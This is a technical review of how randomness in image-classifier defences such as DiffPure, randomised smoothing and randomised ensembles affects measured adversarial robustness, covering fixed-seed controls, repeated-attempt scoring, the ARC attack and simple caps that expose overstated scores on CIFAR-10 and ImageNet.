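In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) built deterministic versions of three random defences and ran PGD against both versions of each on CIFAR-10. They conclude that defenders should avoid randomness where they can, because making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness.

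The results for two of the defences fit that claim. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Its twin reuses the same noise patterns for every image. With about five or more copies per vote, the two versions had the same accuracy under attack. The published defence uses 100 copies. The second defence adds noise once and then nudges the image towards a better score from an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an input looks. Its twin did almost exactly as well as the original at all four attack radii.

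The third defence was DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into pictures in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The hope is that the added noise drowns the attacker's changes and the denoising restores the picture without them. Lucas and colleagues let the defence rotate through a fixed list of noise patterns:

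| Noise patterns in rotation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 (the twin) | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

Here fixing the noise clearly reduced the measured robustness, raising the share of images that the model got wrong under attack from 12% to 33%. Lucas and colleagues point out that the twin keeps 76% of the original score, and infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. This claim is weaker than their general one and fits the table better.

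Even the weaker claim assumes that the attack worked, and there are signs that it did not. Other evaluations put DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images between about 86% and 92%, so 88% under attack is roughly what one would expect with no attack. It is also odd that adding a second pattern halved the error rate, from 33% to 17%, because an attacker who knows both patterns can compute both gradients and average them exactly. The two patterns might protect each other, as in the two-draw example, but it seems more likely that PGD was alternating between the two gradients. By the 2019 advice, a twin that still scores 67% is a reason to check the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

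A twin with fixed randomness also makes brute-force search possible. Lucas and colleagues tested this kind of search on k-Winner-Takes-All, a deterministic defence with a discontinuous function inside the network. They took slices of one to six dimensions through the space around each image and tested a grid of points in each slice. This search identified 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of PGD identified 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. With fresh randomness, the comparison would be much harder to interpret, because a misclassification at one grid point might be due to chance.

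### The same noise in attack and test

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, applied the control to diffusion purification, using a stronger attack. They fixed the noise in all 100 noising and all 100 denoising steps, and used the same noise to build the attack and to test it. On CIFAR-10 they ran 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255 on 1,000 images, computing gradients through the whole chain. On ImageNet they used a radius of 4/255 and 200 images.

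| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, fresh noise | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attack, fresh noise, one gradient per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Attack, fresh noise, EOT with 15 gradients per step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attack, fixed noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Yuezhang and Wei split the score of a random defence into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness}=\text{robustness with fixed noise}+\text{randomness residual}.$$

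They call the first part *bona fide* robustness. On CIFAR-10, the split is 71.9 = 23.7 + 48.2 for the simple attack and 59.3 = 23.7 + 35.6 with EOT. The equation holds by definition, because the residual is the difference between the two scores. The residual depends on the attack as well as on the defence, since it falls from 48.2 to 35.6 with EOT.

Yuezhang and Wei attribute the whole residual to gradient masking, but the evidence for this is mixed. Perturbations built for two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08, and accuracy was 77.4% when a perturbation built for one seed was tested on another. EOT did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.17 between its perturbations and the fixed-seed ones. Yuezhang and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack, one built against one model and used on another, because it targets the average over draws but is tested on a single draw. But a real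 attacker also has to build a perturbation without knowing the draw. If no single perturbation works against most draws, some of the residual is real protection against an attacker with one try.

A separate prediction supports the 23.7% figure. With the noise fixed, purification pulls similar images together. Altered copies that started about 1.0 from their centre ended 0.24 from it, so the attacker's change reaches the classifier at about a quarter of its original size. Yuezhang and Wei combined this shrinkage with the size of change needed to fool the classifier alone, and predicted 26.0% robustness. For two variants of the purifier, they predicted 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 34.9% and 10.9%. The predictions use no gradients through the diffusion model, so gradient masking there can't have inflated them.

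The ImageNet figure is less reliable. Full gradients required too much compute, so the attack used BPDA, which here approximates them by treating the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. The twin's true robustness is therefore probably below 29.5%.

### Gradients through the diffusion steps

On CIFAR-10, one twin of a diffusion purifier scored 67% and another 23.7%. Part of the gap could come from the attack radius. Lucas and colleagues do not state the radius, the number of gradients averaged or the number of images used for DiffPure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that the original DiffPure evaluation used two limits on CIFAR-10, either 8/255 for any single colour value or 0.5 for the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line length of the whole change. In Yuezhang and Wei's experiments, PGD changes within 8/255 had an average $\ell_2$ length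 of about 1.08, more than twice the 0.5 limit.

The gradients are a more likely cause. An ordinary backward pass through 100 denoising steps needs more memory than a graphics card has, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers judged this attack flawed. Lucas and colleagues ran each defence's published code with the original PGD implementation, so their evaluation probably had the same problem. Fixing the seed makes a gradient repeatable but does not correct errors that have other causes.

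Evaluators have tried several ways round the memory limit. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* attacked a coarser version of the defence, with a fifth as many denoising steps, each five times as large. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to memory limits, vanishing or exploding gradients, and large randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that AutoAttack's "rand" setting sometimes did worse against them than the standard one, and uses PGD with EOT and exact gradients instead. Checkpointing makes exact gradients possible by storing only the image after each step and recomputing everything else during the backward pass.

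Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In one case, the forward and backward passes stored time in different number formats, and rounding errors made them run the denoising network at slightly different times. In another, the backward pass drew new noise instead of reusing the old noise. Some purifiers compare the image with the original input at each step to guide the denoising, and the earlier code left that path out of the gradient.

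The missing path mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its published accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues reduced it to 25.78% using correct gradients, with the defence taking a majority vote over 128 purified copies. For DiffPure with one prediction per image, correct gradients lowered accuracy from an earlier 62.11% to 48.05% in ten attack steps, where earlier work had used up to 100. When DiffPure used a vote over ten purified copies, the BPDA shortcut left accuracy at 72.27%, and exact gradients left it at 39.45%.

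The published CIFAR-10 scores for DiffPure and close variants now look like this. All are for a radius of 8/255, except perhaps those of Lucas and colleagues:

| Evaluation | Fresh noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues (original) | 70.64% | – |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.84% | – |
| Lucas and colleagues | 88% | 67% |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% | – |
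| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | – | 16.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | – |
| Yuezhang and Wei | 59.3% | 23.7% |

The evaluations used somewhat different diffusion models and classifiers, so differences of a few points mean little, but three of them gave 46% to 48% with fresh noise, well below the 59.3% that Yuezhang and Wei got with their own EOT attack. Using these lower figures reduces the residual from 35.6 points to about 24. Roughly a third of the original 70.64% was therefore due to a weak attack, and another third disappeared when the randomness was fixed. Nobody has shown how much of that second third an even stronger attack could remove.

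### Repeated attempts

These scores mostly give the attacker one try. Someone sending spam can usually send the same message again, and a model with fresh noise offers a new chance each time. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each independent try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability

$$p^N.$$

If a random defence resists an adversarial input with probability $p=0.95$ on each independent try, the probability that it resists every try is 0.60 after ten tries and 0.36 after 20. Lucas and colleagues call this effect the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. A deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same input doesn't help the attacker.

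Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that scoring a random defence on one prediction understates this risk. They count an image as robust only if the model classifies several purified copies, typically ten, all correctly. The number is limited on the assumption that a system such as a login page would lock the attacker out after that many attempts. Kassis and colleagues reply that many systems, such as spam filters, have no such limit. Using a similar ten-copy rule and exact gradients, they measured a robust accuracy of 17.19% for DiffPure.

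Repeated evaluation can also make a random defence look worse than it is. A random model sometimes misclassifies ordinary images, so if any mistake counts as a failure, more tries lower its score. If the model is right 95% of the time on each unaltered image, its score over 20 tries is 36% without any attack. An evaluator who compared a score of 36% under attack with the single-try accuracy of 95% would wrongly attribute the 59-point drop to the attack. Lucas and colleagues' demonstration of the nag factor shows this effect. They resubmitted test images with no adversarial change, and the curve, which falls as the number of tries grows, is labelled "robust accuracy".

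When an attack submits each image many times, the evaluator has to submit the clean images equally often and score both sets by the same rule. Only the difference between the two scores is due to the attack. The clean score can't be calculated from average accuracy alone. Suppose an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly on all of 20 independent tries. A model that is always right on 90% of images and right half the time on the other 10% has an average accuracy of 95% and scores about 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time on every image has the same average accuracy but scores about 36%.

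The number of tries should include those made during the attack. Kassis and colleagues describe an attack that checks ten purified copies at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first success, so one image can be tested on as many as 1,000 draws. An image that the model gets right 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of being classified correctly on all 1,000. The paper lists a clean accuracy of 89.06% beside the 17.19%, but the drop measures the attack's effect alone only if the clean images were tested on as many draws. The majority-vote result, a fall in accuracy from 91.02% to 39.45%, is safer evidence because isolated chance errors rarely change a vote of ten.

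### What the proof for randomised smoothing covers

Voting also gives randomised smoothing a mathematical guarantee, which none of the other defences in this section has. Cohen and colleagues proposed the method in its standard form in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise to copies of the image and returns the most common label. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues explain in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) that a statistical test compares the two most frequent labels, and the classifier can decline to answer if the vote is too close.

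Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the share of all possible noisy copies that get the correct label. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if $\delta$ is short compared with σ. In the worst case, the correctly labelled copies all lie on one side of a plane perpendicular to $\delta$, and their share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means

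$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, no input change with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.58 can alter the vote. The argument uses no gradients and makes no assumption about the network, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

However, the guarantee applies only to one image at a time and to one measure of distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about three times the certified radius in this example. That radius covers such changes only up to about 2.7/255 per value. The defender must also estimate the true $p$ from a sample, often thousands of noisy copies per image, and accept a small chance of error.

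Kassis and colleagues object that attackers can make changes that are hard to see but lie outside the certified radius. Their attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits how different the picture looks, rather than the norm of the change. It cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even when DiffPure took a vote over 128 purified copies. That vote has no certificate, so the result doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows that a norm limit can exclude effective attacks that are hard to see.

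Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the seed cancels the certificate, because an attacker could fit the change to the known noise patterns. In their experiments, fixing the seed did not make PGD more effective when the vote used five or more copies. This makes sense if the protection comes from averaging. As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on one answer for each image, and random sampling becomes a practical way to compute that answer.

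A defence that draws once per prediction is more vulnerable to repeated attempts than one that takes a vote over many draws. Suppose that 80% of noisy copies of an attacked image get the correct label. A single draw has about a 1% chance of being right 20 times in a row. A majority vote of 101 copies is wrong less than one time in a billion, so the attacker gains almost nothing by resubmitting the image. If the attack pushes the correct share down to 20% and the other copies agree on one wrong label, the vote is almost always wrong, while a single draw is still right one time in five.

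If a defence votes over several random draws, its fixed-randomness twin should fix all of those draws and keep the vote. A twin with only one draw also loses the averaging, so the evaluator would mistake the vote's contribution to robustness for an effect of unpredictability.

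## Does picking an ensemble member at random add robustness?

A randomised ensemble keeps a short list of models and picks one at random for each prediction. Its fixed-seed version is a single member of the list, which an evaluator can attack with standard tools. Because the list is short, an attacker can also average over all the members exactly. The gradient then has no sampling noise, so noise can't explain an inflated score.

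Call the members $f_1,\dots,f_M$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the probability of drawing member $i$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, changed by $\delta$, the ensemble's expected accuracy is

$$A(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta)=y\right].$$

The attacker knows every member and its probability of being drawn, but not which member will be drawn next, and looks for the permitted change that makes $A(\delta)$ smallest. If a change fools only one member, which is drawn with probability 0.3, the expected accuracy on that image is 0.7. The ensemble's robust accuracy is the smallest $A(\delta)$ for each image, averaged over all test images.

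Members are usually separately trained networks, although some defences use subnetworks cut from an untrained network. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a model accidentally left in training mode also behaves like a randomised ensemble, because it keeps switching off random units.

Picking one ensemble member at random for each prediction is appealing partly because it takes less compute than a conventional ensemble, which runs all its members and combines their outputs. The security argument is that members may have different weaknesses. If no single change to an input fools them all, the attacker can't be sure of fooling the member that is drawn.

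### The game-theoretic case

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, formalised this idea as a game in which the defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a change for each input, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They proved that for two-class problems, if the attacker incurs a small penalty for making changes, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, which would be a classifier and an attack such that neither side could do better by switching. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every input towards the other class, even where this achieves nothing, and the game can then have a trivial equilibrium.

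An attacker who is penalised for changing inputs moves only those close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The defender's best response is to change the labels in the strips where the attack has altered the mix of classes. The resulting classifier has different weak spots, so the attacker changes the attack. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player whose choice is predictable can always be beaten. Pinot and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic classifier, choosing at random between it and the best response to its optimal attack gives a lower penalised risk than using it alone, as long as the original classifier is chosen with high enough probability.

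They illustrate the gain with a small set of points in a plane. An attacker can make the best ordinary classifier misclassify eight of them. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. With a 50/50 mixture of the two classifiers, two of the old attacks still work every time, six work half the time, and three new ones work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

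Their practical method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), builds a pair of networks. The first gets ordinary adversarial training. The second gets standard training on adversarial examples made against the first, so it learns to classify inputs that the first gets wrong. In the main experiments, the ensemble used the first network for 80% of predictions and the second for the rest. Pinot and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps of expected-loss PGD, using the exact average of the two members' losses. The ensemble's accuracy under attack was 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for adversarial training alone.

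The theorem does not guarantee these figures. It assumes two classes, an attacker penalised for changing the input, and a second classifier that is an exact best response. The experiments used 10 or 100 classes, an attacker with no penalty for changes within the radius, and a second trained network that was not guaranteed to be a best response.

### When mixing can help

Later work found the exact condition for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each member wrong. Let $q$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but can't fool both with the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a mixture beats the better member if and only if

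$$q>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

The best split is then 50/50, and the attacker succeeds at a rate of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$. If the condition fails, the defender should use the better member every time. An uneven split is never the unique best choice. When a search over splits picks 80/20 or 90/10, as it did for BAT, the attack used in the search has probably missed some adversarial examples.

It is hard for BAT pairs to meet this condition because the second network has no robustness of its own. In one pair that the same two researchers built, the first member kept 45.7% accuracy under attack and the second kept 0%, so $\eta_1$ = 54.3% and $\eta_2$ = 100%. Mixing helps only if $q$ exceeds 45.7%, but $q$ can't be more than 54.3%, since it counts only inputs on which the first member is vulnerable. So on at least 84% of those inputs, no single change could be able to fool both networks. That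 is unlikely, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Even with the largest possible $q$, robust accuracy could not exceed 50% at any split.

For any number of members, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, express the benefit as a "matching penny gap", named after a game in which one player tries to guess the side of the other's coin. For each input, add up the probabilities of all the members that an attacker could fool one at a time. Then subtract the largest total probability that a single change can fool at once. They proved that

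$$\text{ensemble risk}=\text{average risk of the members}-\text{average gap},$$

where risk means the attacker's success rate. The gap is never negative, so a randomised ensemble is never less robust than its members are on average. To beat its best member, it needs an average gap larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. In one of their examples, no straight-line classifier can get its risk below 1/3, but a 50/50 mixture of two such classifiers has a risk of 1/4. The gap supplies the missing 1/12.

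That comparison is a little unfair to deterministic methods, since a defender could also let the members vote. For two-class problems, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some deterministic weighted vote is always at least as robust as the random draw. Suppose the random ensemble outputs class 1 with probability $h(x)$. For each threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, we can define a deterministic classifier that outputs class 1 whenever $h(x)>t$. The risk of the random ensemble equals the average risk of these classifiers over all thresholds, so at least one of them must do as well as the ensemble. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker is penalised for changing inputs and the attacker here is not. The random draw may still take less compute, since the vote has to run every member.

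The threshold argument does not hold with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) constructs data distributions for which the best random classifier is significantly more robust than the best deterministic one, and identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomisation to help. Randomisation could therefore help in theory on a dataset like CIFAR-10. Whether a particular ensemble benefits depends on how often a single change to an input can fool several members, which an evaluator can estimate only with an attack that looks for such changes.

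### Why expected-loss PGD can miss both members

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warned that averaging the loss over all members, the seemingly natural way to attack them together, could be "arbitrarily ineffective". Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) used linear classifiers to show why in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*.

In a small example of the same kind, the input is a point at (0, 0), and the attacker may move it up to 1 in any direction. Member 1 gives the wrong answer if the first coordinate exceeds 0.8, and member 2 if the second coordinate exceeds 0.8. The ensemble picks one of the two at random, with equal probability. Moving the point to (1, 0) fools member 1, and moving it to (0, 1) fools member 2, so either move halves the expected accuracy. No allowed move fools both, because both coordinates would have to exceed 0.8, which requires moving the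 point more than 1.13.

Expected-loss PGD follows the average of the two members' gradients. At the starting point, one gradient points right and the other points up, with equal length, so the average points diagonally. The attack ends at about (0.71, 0.71), where both members are still correct, and the evaluator records 100% robust accuracy instead of the true 50%.

More steps or restarts won't fix this. If each member's score is 0.8 minus its coordinate and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the average loss is 0.648 at the diagonal point and only 0.585 at (1, 0). The gradient is correct and the optimiser finds the true maximum, which is the diagonal point. But average loss is the wrong quantity to maximise, because it rises as a point approaches either boundary, while accuracy changes only when the point crosses one.

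The same thing happens under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Suppose two linear members have weights of equal size whose signs agree on half the pixels. The averaged gradient is zero on the other half, so the attack does not change those pixels. Each member's score therefore falls only half as far as it would under an attack on that member alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved a general version for linear members: each step of expected-loss PGD is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against an "auxiliary" classifier whose weights are a weighted average of the members' weights. This classifier may not be in the ensemble. In their extreme case, two members have opposite weights, so the gradients cancel and the attack never leaves its starting point. A random start would normally fix this failure, but not the diagonal one above.

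They also saw the effect in real networks. Against a BAT pair, searching harder for a high loss made expected-loss PGD slightly weaker. Accuracy under attack rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random starting point, and to 62.95% with ten restarts, keeping the result with the highest loss. Averaging the members' raw scores instead of their losses made little or no difference.

### The ARC attack

The alternative that they proposed is called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It works on one member at a time and judges each move by the ensemble's accuracy instead of its loss:

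1. Start from the original image and sort the members from most to least likely.
2. Take the first member and treat it as linear near the current image. For each competing class, divide the gap between the two scores by the size of that gap's gradient, which estimates the distance to the border with that class. Pick the nearest border and find the direction that reaches it fastest.
3. Combine this direction with the changes already made for earlier members in the same round. If the border is within one step, give the new direction enough weight to fool the current member, as far as the linear approximation holds. Rescale the result to the step size and project it back within the attack radius.
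4. Run all the members on the new image and calculate the expected accuracy exactly. Keep the change if accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go through the remaining members in the same way, then begin another round from the best image so far.

In the two-coordinate example, ARC first moves the point to (1, 0), which fools member 1 and lowers expected accuracy to 50%. For member 2, it adds an upward push about four times as long and rescales the total, which gives roughly (0.24, 0.97). This fools member 2 instead of member 1, so expected accuracy is still 50%, the lowest value possible.

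For two-class linear members that all classify the original correctly, ARC provably lowers the expected accuracy whenever some permitted change can. It may not find the lowest possible accuracy, so its scores are upper bounds, like those from any other attack. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) both show that finding the lowest value is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) found that existing attacks on randomised ensembles lacked at least one of two desirable properties, and proposed another attack, the lattice climber.

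They are much tighter, though. Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt BAT with five kinds of network and attacked each pair on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255. The ensembles drew their first member about 90% of the time.

| Network | One adversarially trained model, PGD | BAT pair, expected-loss PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
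| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

For ResNet-20, an apparent gain of 15 points over a single model became a loss of five under ARC. The paper concludes that randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models, but the loss is inflated because the table compares ARC on the pair with PGD on the single model. ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against single models, and it reduced the first ResNet-20 member's accuracy to 42.36%. When ARC is used on both, the pair is less than two points worse. The safer conclusion is that the second member adds no robustness, since accuracy under ARC was highest when the ensemble always used the first member.

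The gap was larger for DVERGE, a training method designed to give ensemble members different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks and drew each with equal probability. The networks seemed to have different weaknesses, since an attack built on one left the others about 87% accurate, although each was defenceless against an attack on itself. Expected-loss PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, roughly the level of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. On average, fewer than one member in six was still right under ARC, so it must often have found changes that fooled two or three networks at once. Attacks on single members had not revealed such changes because they target only one network at a time.

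### A cap from attacking one member

An evaluator can show that some of these scores are wrong without using ARC, by attacking one member on its own and testing the whole ensemble on the resulting images. The bound below and the figures derived from it were calculated for this report and are not results from the papers.

Suppose the ensemble draws member $j$ with probability $\alpha$, and an attack on that member alone leaves it with robust accuracy $r$. On the altered images, the ensemble draws member $j$ with probability $\alpha$ and is then right on a share $r$ of them. The rest of the time it draws another member, which at best is always right. Therefore

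$$\text{robust accuracy of the ensemble}\;\le\;\alpha r+(1-\alpha)=1-\alpha(1-r).$$

Replaying these images is a legitimate attack if they stay within the same radius. A reported score above the cap overstates the ensemble's robust accuracy, whatever attack produced it.

For the ResNet-20 pair, $\alpha$ is about 0.9 and $r$ is 45.7%, so the cap is about 51%, and the 61.1% from expected-loss PGD cannot be the true value. The results for the other four pairs also exceed their caps, by 3.7 to 7.2 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the replay itself and found it much more effective than expected-loss PGD when the first member's share was between 80% and 100%.

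The original BAT results fail the same test, and anyone could have found the error in 2020 from the published table. The adversarially trained model listed beside the ensemble had 42% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. If the first member was equally robust, its 80% share caps the ensemble's accuracy at 53.6%, but Pinot and colleagues reported 55%. Under an attack that limits the $\ell_2$ length of the change to 0.8, the single model had 35% accuracy, which gives a cap of 48%, but the reported figure was 53%.

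A score below the cap can still overstate robustness. Each DVERGE network has a share of one third and a robust accuracy of zero, so the cap is about 67%. The ensemble's score of 43.4% is well below that, but it is at least 28 points too high. The replay would not have caught the error either. If the attacked network is always wrong and the other two are right 87% of the time, the replay leaves the ensemble at about 58%, which is above its score. ARC also showed that expected-loss PGD had overstated the robustness of all five CIFAR-10 BAT pairs trained and attacked under an $\ell_2$ limit, by 4 to 14 points, but only the ResNet-20 pair had a score above its cap.

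The cap also weakens as the number of members grows. With 100 equally likely members, it is always at least 99%, so it is useless for defences that draw fresh noise from a continuous range.

A slightly more careful replay gives a tighter limit. The evaluator attacks every member separately and, for each image, keeps whichever attack does the most damage to the ensemble. In the ResNet-20 pair, the first member is vulnerable on 54.3% of images, and fooling it there costs the ensemble 0.9 of its accuracy on each. On the remaining images, the attacker can still fool the second member, which costs 0.1. The limit is

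$$1-0.543\times0.9-0.457\times0.1\approx0.47,$$

four to five points lower than the simple cap, at the price of one extra attack.

### A front end that hides gradients

In the BAT and DVERGE experiments, the members had usable gradients, but the attack combined them badly. Boytsov and colleagues studied a worse case, in which each member also masked its gradients.

They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. This front end seems unlikely to mask gradients, because it is differentiable throughout, contains no rounding or random step, and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, with a tiny learning rate of around $10^{-6}$ and for at most one pass through the data. The front end learned to return almost the same image it received, so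 accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Training this light should not make a classifier robust, and it didn't. But it nearly disabled gradient attacks, on three datasets and with every type of classifier tried. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the front end from the effect of drawing one of three members at random:

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD bypassing the front end |
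|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks, random draw | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three networks with front ends, random draw | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD and the random draw stops the gradient-free Square attack, but neither stops both. Combined, they stop both attacks even though the ensemble has almost no robustness. The attack that bypasses the front end is a form of BPDA, which can ignore the front end when computing gradients because the front end barely alters the image.

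Square probably fails because it relies on comparing outputs from different queries. When a randomly chosen member answers each query, the comparison mostly reflects which member answered. Random selection can thus raise an ordinary ensemble's Square score from 1% to 76% without making it any harder to fool. A good score against a gradient-free attack is usually reassuring about gradient masking, but not for a model whose outputs are randomised.

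Ordinary ImageNet ensembles did not show this resistance to Square. A ResNet-18 ensemble without front ends fell to 2%, the same as a single network, and the other ensembles also closely matched their single networks under every attack. This would be expected if the three members were copies of the same pretrained network, because picking one at random would not change the output.

Boytsov and colleagues found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% were close to zero. They still inferred gradient masking, because accuracy under gradient attack did not fall to zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by its full range. They do not explain how such a simple front end produces this effect.

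The most extreme scores came from combining the front end with a classifier that already had some adversarial training. The next table gives results on 500 CIFAR-10 images, all attacked at 8/255. AutoAttack means the standard package for the single model, and the averaged gradient attacks followed by Square for the ensemble. The adaptive attack builds each adversarial image against the classifier without its front end, then tests the full model on it. The last column gives the single-member cap, assuming every member is as weak under the adaptive attack as the single model tested.

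| Radius used to train the classifier | One model, AutoAttack | One model, adaptive | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, adaptive | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% | 72% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% | 78% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% | 81% |

In the first row, AutoAttack overstated the ensemble's robustness by more than 72 points. The ensemble's score of 90.8% would have beaten the 71.1% of the best CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard at the time, had the leaderboard accepted random models. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss and say they ran into the problem themselves.

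The 72% cap immediately shows that this score is too high. An evaluator who never thought of bypassing the front end could also have found this, because standard AutoAttack on a single member, including Square, leaves 41.0% accuracy. That gives a cap of 80%, more than ten points below the reported figure. Gradient attacks alone would not have been enough, because they leave the single model at 92.4% and give a cap of about 97%. The attacks on the single member should therefore include a gradient-free one, which works much better without the random draw.

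The last row escapes. Its score of 80.2% is just under the cap of 81%, although the ensemble's robust accuracy is at most 45.2%.

### Ensembles with usable gradients

Boytsov and colleagues removed the front ends to test whether AutoAttack had failed on these ensembles because it can't handle a random choice between models. Ordinary PGD, with no averaging, had already brought the accuracy of their plain CIFAR-10 ensembles close to zero, apparently because members with the same architecture share adversarial examples. They therefore built ensembles that would be harder to attack from three different architectures, a ResNet-152, a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained.

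| Training radius | Members attacked separately with PGD, average | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD now overstates robustness by up to 35 points, because each step follows the gradient of whichever member the ensemble draws at random. AutoAttack averages its gradients and lowers the scores to or below the average of the individual members. AutoAttack can therefore handle a random choice between quite different networks when their gradients are usable, and the 90.8% above depended on gradient masking as well as randomness.

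These figures also show little sign of benefit from the random draw. In theory, an ensemble is at least as robust as its members are on average. The ensemble scores under AutoAttack were slightly below the members' average under PGD, so either PGD overstated the members' robustness or the difference is sampling error, which is up to six points here. A fair test would run AutoAttack on each member too.

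The failure of expected-loss PGD also seems to depend on how the members were trained. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately, using ordinary adversarial training with different random seeds. ARC was still a stronger attack than expected-loss PGD on the resulting ensemble, but only slightly. The errors of expected-loss PGD were large for ensembles whose members were trained to have different weaknesses, which makes their gradients point in different directions.

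Random choice between networks that are all robust does appear to help a little. The eight-network ensemble gained less than three points over a single network. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theory to design a better training method, BARRE. It trains each new member on adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, including the new member, so that no member ends up defenceless as in BAT. They measured all of the following scores with ARC on CIFAR-10:

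| Network | One adversarially trained model | Random draw from separately trained members | Random draw from BARRE members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

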